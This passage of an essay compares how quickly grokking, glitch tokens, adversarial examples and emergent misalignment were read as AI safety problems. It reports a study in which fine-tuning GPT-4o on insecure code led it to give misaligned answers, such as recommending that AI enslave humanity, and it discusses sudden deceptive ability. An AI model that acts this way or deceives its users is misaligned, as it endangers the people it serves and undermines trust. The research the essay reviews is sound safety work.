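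Smaller training sets made the delay much longer. In another task, when the network trained on 25 to 30 per cent of the table, removing one percentage point of the data raised the median time to generalise by 40 to 50 per cent. At 45 per cent per point, removing five points would make generalising take about 6.4 times as long (1.45⁵).

Power and colleagues presented such tables as a convenient place to study generalisation and made no claim about safety. Alignment researchers knew about the result within three months, because Rohin Shah summarised it in *Alignment Newsletter #159* (2021), dated 4 August. He filed it under other progress in AI and introduced his opinion with "Another interesting fact about neural net generalization!" He guessed that a network that has memorised its data drifts around until it happens on the general rule and then stays there. So the delay in this case wasn't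 due to alignment researchers being unaware of the anomaly.

The first explicit safety reading found came on 15 August 2022 from Nanda and Lieberum (2022), in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*. This is the same Neel Nanda who later commented on tied embeddings under the first glitch-token post. He worked out how a small network added numbers modulo 113 after training on 30 per cent of the pairs. The network had turned the numbers x and y into waves, and combined them with a school identity:

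cos(w(x + y)) = cos(wx) cos(wy) − sin(wx) sin(wy)

The network scored each candidate answer z by cos(w(x + y − z)), where the frequency w is 2πk/113 for some whole number k. For 100 + 20, the correct answer is 120 − 113 = 7, which gets the highest possible score, cos(113w) = cos(2πk) = 1. But with k = 1, the neighbouring answer 8 scores 0.998, which is too close to 1 to separate the two answers well. The network therefore added up the scores from several frequencies, which are all high together only at the correct answer.

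Because Nanda knew the algorithm, he could track its growth. At different points in training, he removed the network's access to part of it and measured how much performance on the training data fell. The drop grew smoothly long before the network could solve unseen problems, which contradicts the idea of a random drift. He concluded that memorising is easier to reach than the general rule but needs larger weights, so weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, keeps pushing the network towards the general rule. He also predicted that other tasks with a sudden improvement would show grokking if he limited the data and used weight decay, and he produced it in three more.

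The safety argument was more about sudden changes than about grokking itself. If most abilities form abruptly in training, a model could go from not trying to deceive to deceiving very well between one test and the next. Nanda wrote, "It is less likely that we'll see warning shots", meaning small failures that would alert people in time.

Nanda had done the project on holiday because the puzzle fascinated him, and he called his case for its relevance to alignment "post-hoc reasoning". He thought grokking was probably not relevant to large models, since they rarely see the same data twice. When one reader described the project as some of the most significant alignment work in years, he replied that he wouldn't put it in that class. The later post *Mesa-Optimizers via Grokking* extended his argument, proposing that a powerful system with its own goals might "emerge suddenly" in the same way.

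Nanda's measurements point partly in the opposite direction, because the network changed gradually inside even though its performance on unseen problems improved abruptly. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023), the formal version of the work, presents measures that track this gradual change. A developer could in principle use such a measure as an early warning. But Nanda had to work out the algorithm the network had learned before he could build his, and nobody can yet do that for deception in a large model.

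Late generalisation causes little harm to mitigate, but researchers could shorten the delay from the start. The original team found that weight decay more than halved the data needed compared with most other changes. In Nanda's network, using a hundredth of the usual weight decay made grokking take 60 times as long. In October 2022, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark reported in *Omnigrok* that they could eliminate grokking in tables of this kind and induce it in tasks with images, language and molecules. They attributed grokking to a mismatch in how weight size affects error on training data and on unseen data. Large weights can fit the training data well, but unseen data requires weights of an intermediate size.

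Researchers have not settled on one explanation of grokking. Bertolotti and Cazzola note numerous theories in *A Survey on Grokking*, and Nanda said that he had only reduced his confusion about grokking to his confusion about sudden changes in training.

### Emergent misalignment

Jan Betley and colleagues released *Emergent Misalignment* in February 2025. Several of them worked on AI safety, including Owain Evans, who leads the research group Truthful AI. They fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model further) on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a coding request with insecure code and doesn't mention the fault. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming.

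On eight questions selected for the main test, about 20 per cent of the fine-tuned GPT-4o's answers were misaligned. Some recommended that AI enslave humanity, and others gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to these questions. On a broader set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6 per cent, so the 20 per cent figure depends partly on which questions were chosen.

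In a control experiment, the researchers kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it for a computer security class. The wider misalignment disappeared, so learning to write insecure code was not enough to cause it. The assistant's apparent deception of the user in the original examples also mattered.

Betley and colleagues presented their finding as a safety problem in their paper's title, "Emergent Misalignment: Narrow finetuning can produce broadly misaligned LLMs", but left a full explanation open. In June 2025 OpenAI researchers reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that they had found patterns inside GPT-4o that correspond to malicious characters. Strengthening or weakening one of these patterns made misaligned answers more or less common, which is evidence that it is part of the cause. The researchers could also restore a misaligned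 model by training it on a few hundred examples of harmless behaviour. This is a practical repair, but a developer has to notice the problem first.

### The four cases together

| Anomaly | First published observation | First safety reading found | First adequate explanation | First mitigation | Lag to the safety reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | December 2013 | December 2014: "designing models that resist adversarial perturbation" | December 2014, in part | With the observation, weak; December 2014, stronger | Up to 12 months |
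| Grokking | 7 May 2021 | 15 August 2022: "less likely that we'll see warning shots" | August 2022, in part | Weight decay in 2021; eliminated in tests, October 2022 | Up to 15 months |
| Glitch tokens | 29 January 2023 | Early February 2023: "interesting new kinds of AI breakages" | Scherlis's note, within about a week | ChatGPT recovers by 14 February 2023, for unknown reasons | About a week |
| Emergent misalignment | February 2025 | The same paper: "broadly misaligned LLMs" | June 2025, in part | With the observation, by changing the training requests; June 2025, by retraining | None |

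A lag of days is short compared with the lags for adversarial examples and grokking, but not compared with the lag for emergent misalignment. The two most recent anomalies, glitch tokens and emergent misalignment, have the two shortest lags, but this isn't strong evidence that lags are shrinking over time. If lags had nothing to do with the year, the two latest of four cases would still have the two shortest lags one time in six. The two older cases also don't fit the trend, since grokking came more than seven years after adversarial examples and had a slightly longer lag.

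The cases divide in the same way by the finders' affiliation. Machine learning researchers without a stated safety aim found adversarial examples and grokking, while people in or near alignment research found glitch tokens and emergent misalignment. Affiliation mattered directly for emergent misalignment, because the finders made the safety claim themselves. Rumbelow and Watkins left that claim to their readers, so their audience mattered more than what they wrote. An alignment audience wasn't enough for grokking to be read as a safety problem, since Shah had described it to such an audience a year before Nanda's post.

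The visible output may matter more. When a model proposes enslaving humanity, the safety concern needs almost no explanation, and a model that insults a user who asked it to repeat a word is at least alarming. When a model mislabels an altered photograph, the error looks like an ordinary mistake until someone explains that an attacker can produce it at will. Grokking appears only as a curve on a chart of training progress, which ends with the model succeeding at its task.

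The order of the columns gives this some support. For adversarial examples and grokking, the first safety reading found appeared in the same text as the first adequate explanation, so readers may have needed to understand the anomaly before connecting it to a risk. For emergent misalignment, the safety reading came four months before even a partial explanation. For glitch tokens, Scherlis's note had already given the cause, but much of Yudkowsky's praise was for how the two researchers had found a failure, which didn't depend on knowing its cause.

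Whether a finding involved a deployed product only partly explains how quickly it was read as a safety problem. Anyone could test a glitch token on ChatGPT, and nobody had a product that depended on a tiny network doing clock arithmetic. But the misaligned version of GPT-4o was not a product either. It existed only because researchers had trained it, and the ordinary GPT-4o that the public used did not give those answers. The connection to a public product made the result feel relevant to readers, but they could not reproduce the fault by typing a question into ChatGPT.

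These four factors can't be separated here because the recent cases are also the ones with finders near alignment research, disturbing text and a link to a famous chatbot. A case with only some of these factors would help, such as a silent fault that safety researchers found in a model with no users. Scherlis's cluster of embeddings comes closest. The long silence that followed it is evidence that the finder's affiliation isn't enough by itself to produce a short lag, but the case falls outside the dating rule.

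### Arbitrary dates and missing cases

Small changes to the rule alter the results considerably. The lag for grokking is 465 days counting from the workshop, but 221 days counting from the longer January 2022 version, through which many people first heard of it. Pope (2022), in *Hypothesis*, discussed grokking on the Alignment Forum on 8 February 2022. If a discussion on an alignment site were enough, the lag would be nine months from the workshop or about one month from the January version.

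The start date of the adversarial case is just as uncertain. The paper by Szegedy and colleagues made the anomaly famous among deep learning researchers, but Battista Biggio and others had presented similar attacks three months earlier, in September 2013. They showed that small, deliberate changes could fool classifiers, including ones that detect malicious PDF files, and treated the attacks as a security problem from the outset. If theirs is the first observation, the lag is zero and the pattern across the four cases largely disappears.

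Each end date is the date of the earliest safety reading found, but someone may have made the point earlier in a comment, a lecture or an email. Such remarks are probably harder to find from 2014 than from 2023, which would make the older lags look longer than they were.

Selection has a stronger effect on the recent cases. An anomaly can enter a table like this only after someone has called it a safety matter. By October 2026, one first published in February 2025 can have a lag of at most 20 months, while one from December 2013 can have a lag of almost 13 years. Suppose the true lag is equally likely to be 1, 12, 60 or 120 months, whatever the year. A list compiled now would include all four kinds from 2013, with an average lag of about 48 months, but only the two shortest from early 2025, with an average of 6.5 months. The average lag would seem to have fallen sevenfold even though the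 true lags had not changed.

The table leaves out anomalies that nobody ever connects to safety. Suppose there were eight anomalies, four with roughly the lags in the table and four with no safety reading after three years. The median lag would be about six months for the first four but over two years for all eight, because it would lie midway between the fourth lag, about 15 months, and the fifth, more than 36 months. Nobody knows how many anomalies have never been connected to safety, and some may be in the appendices of papers on other topics.
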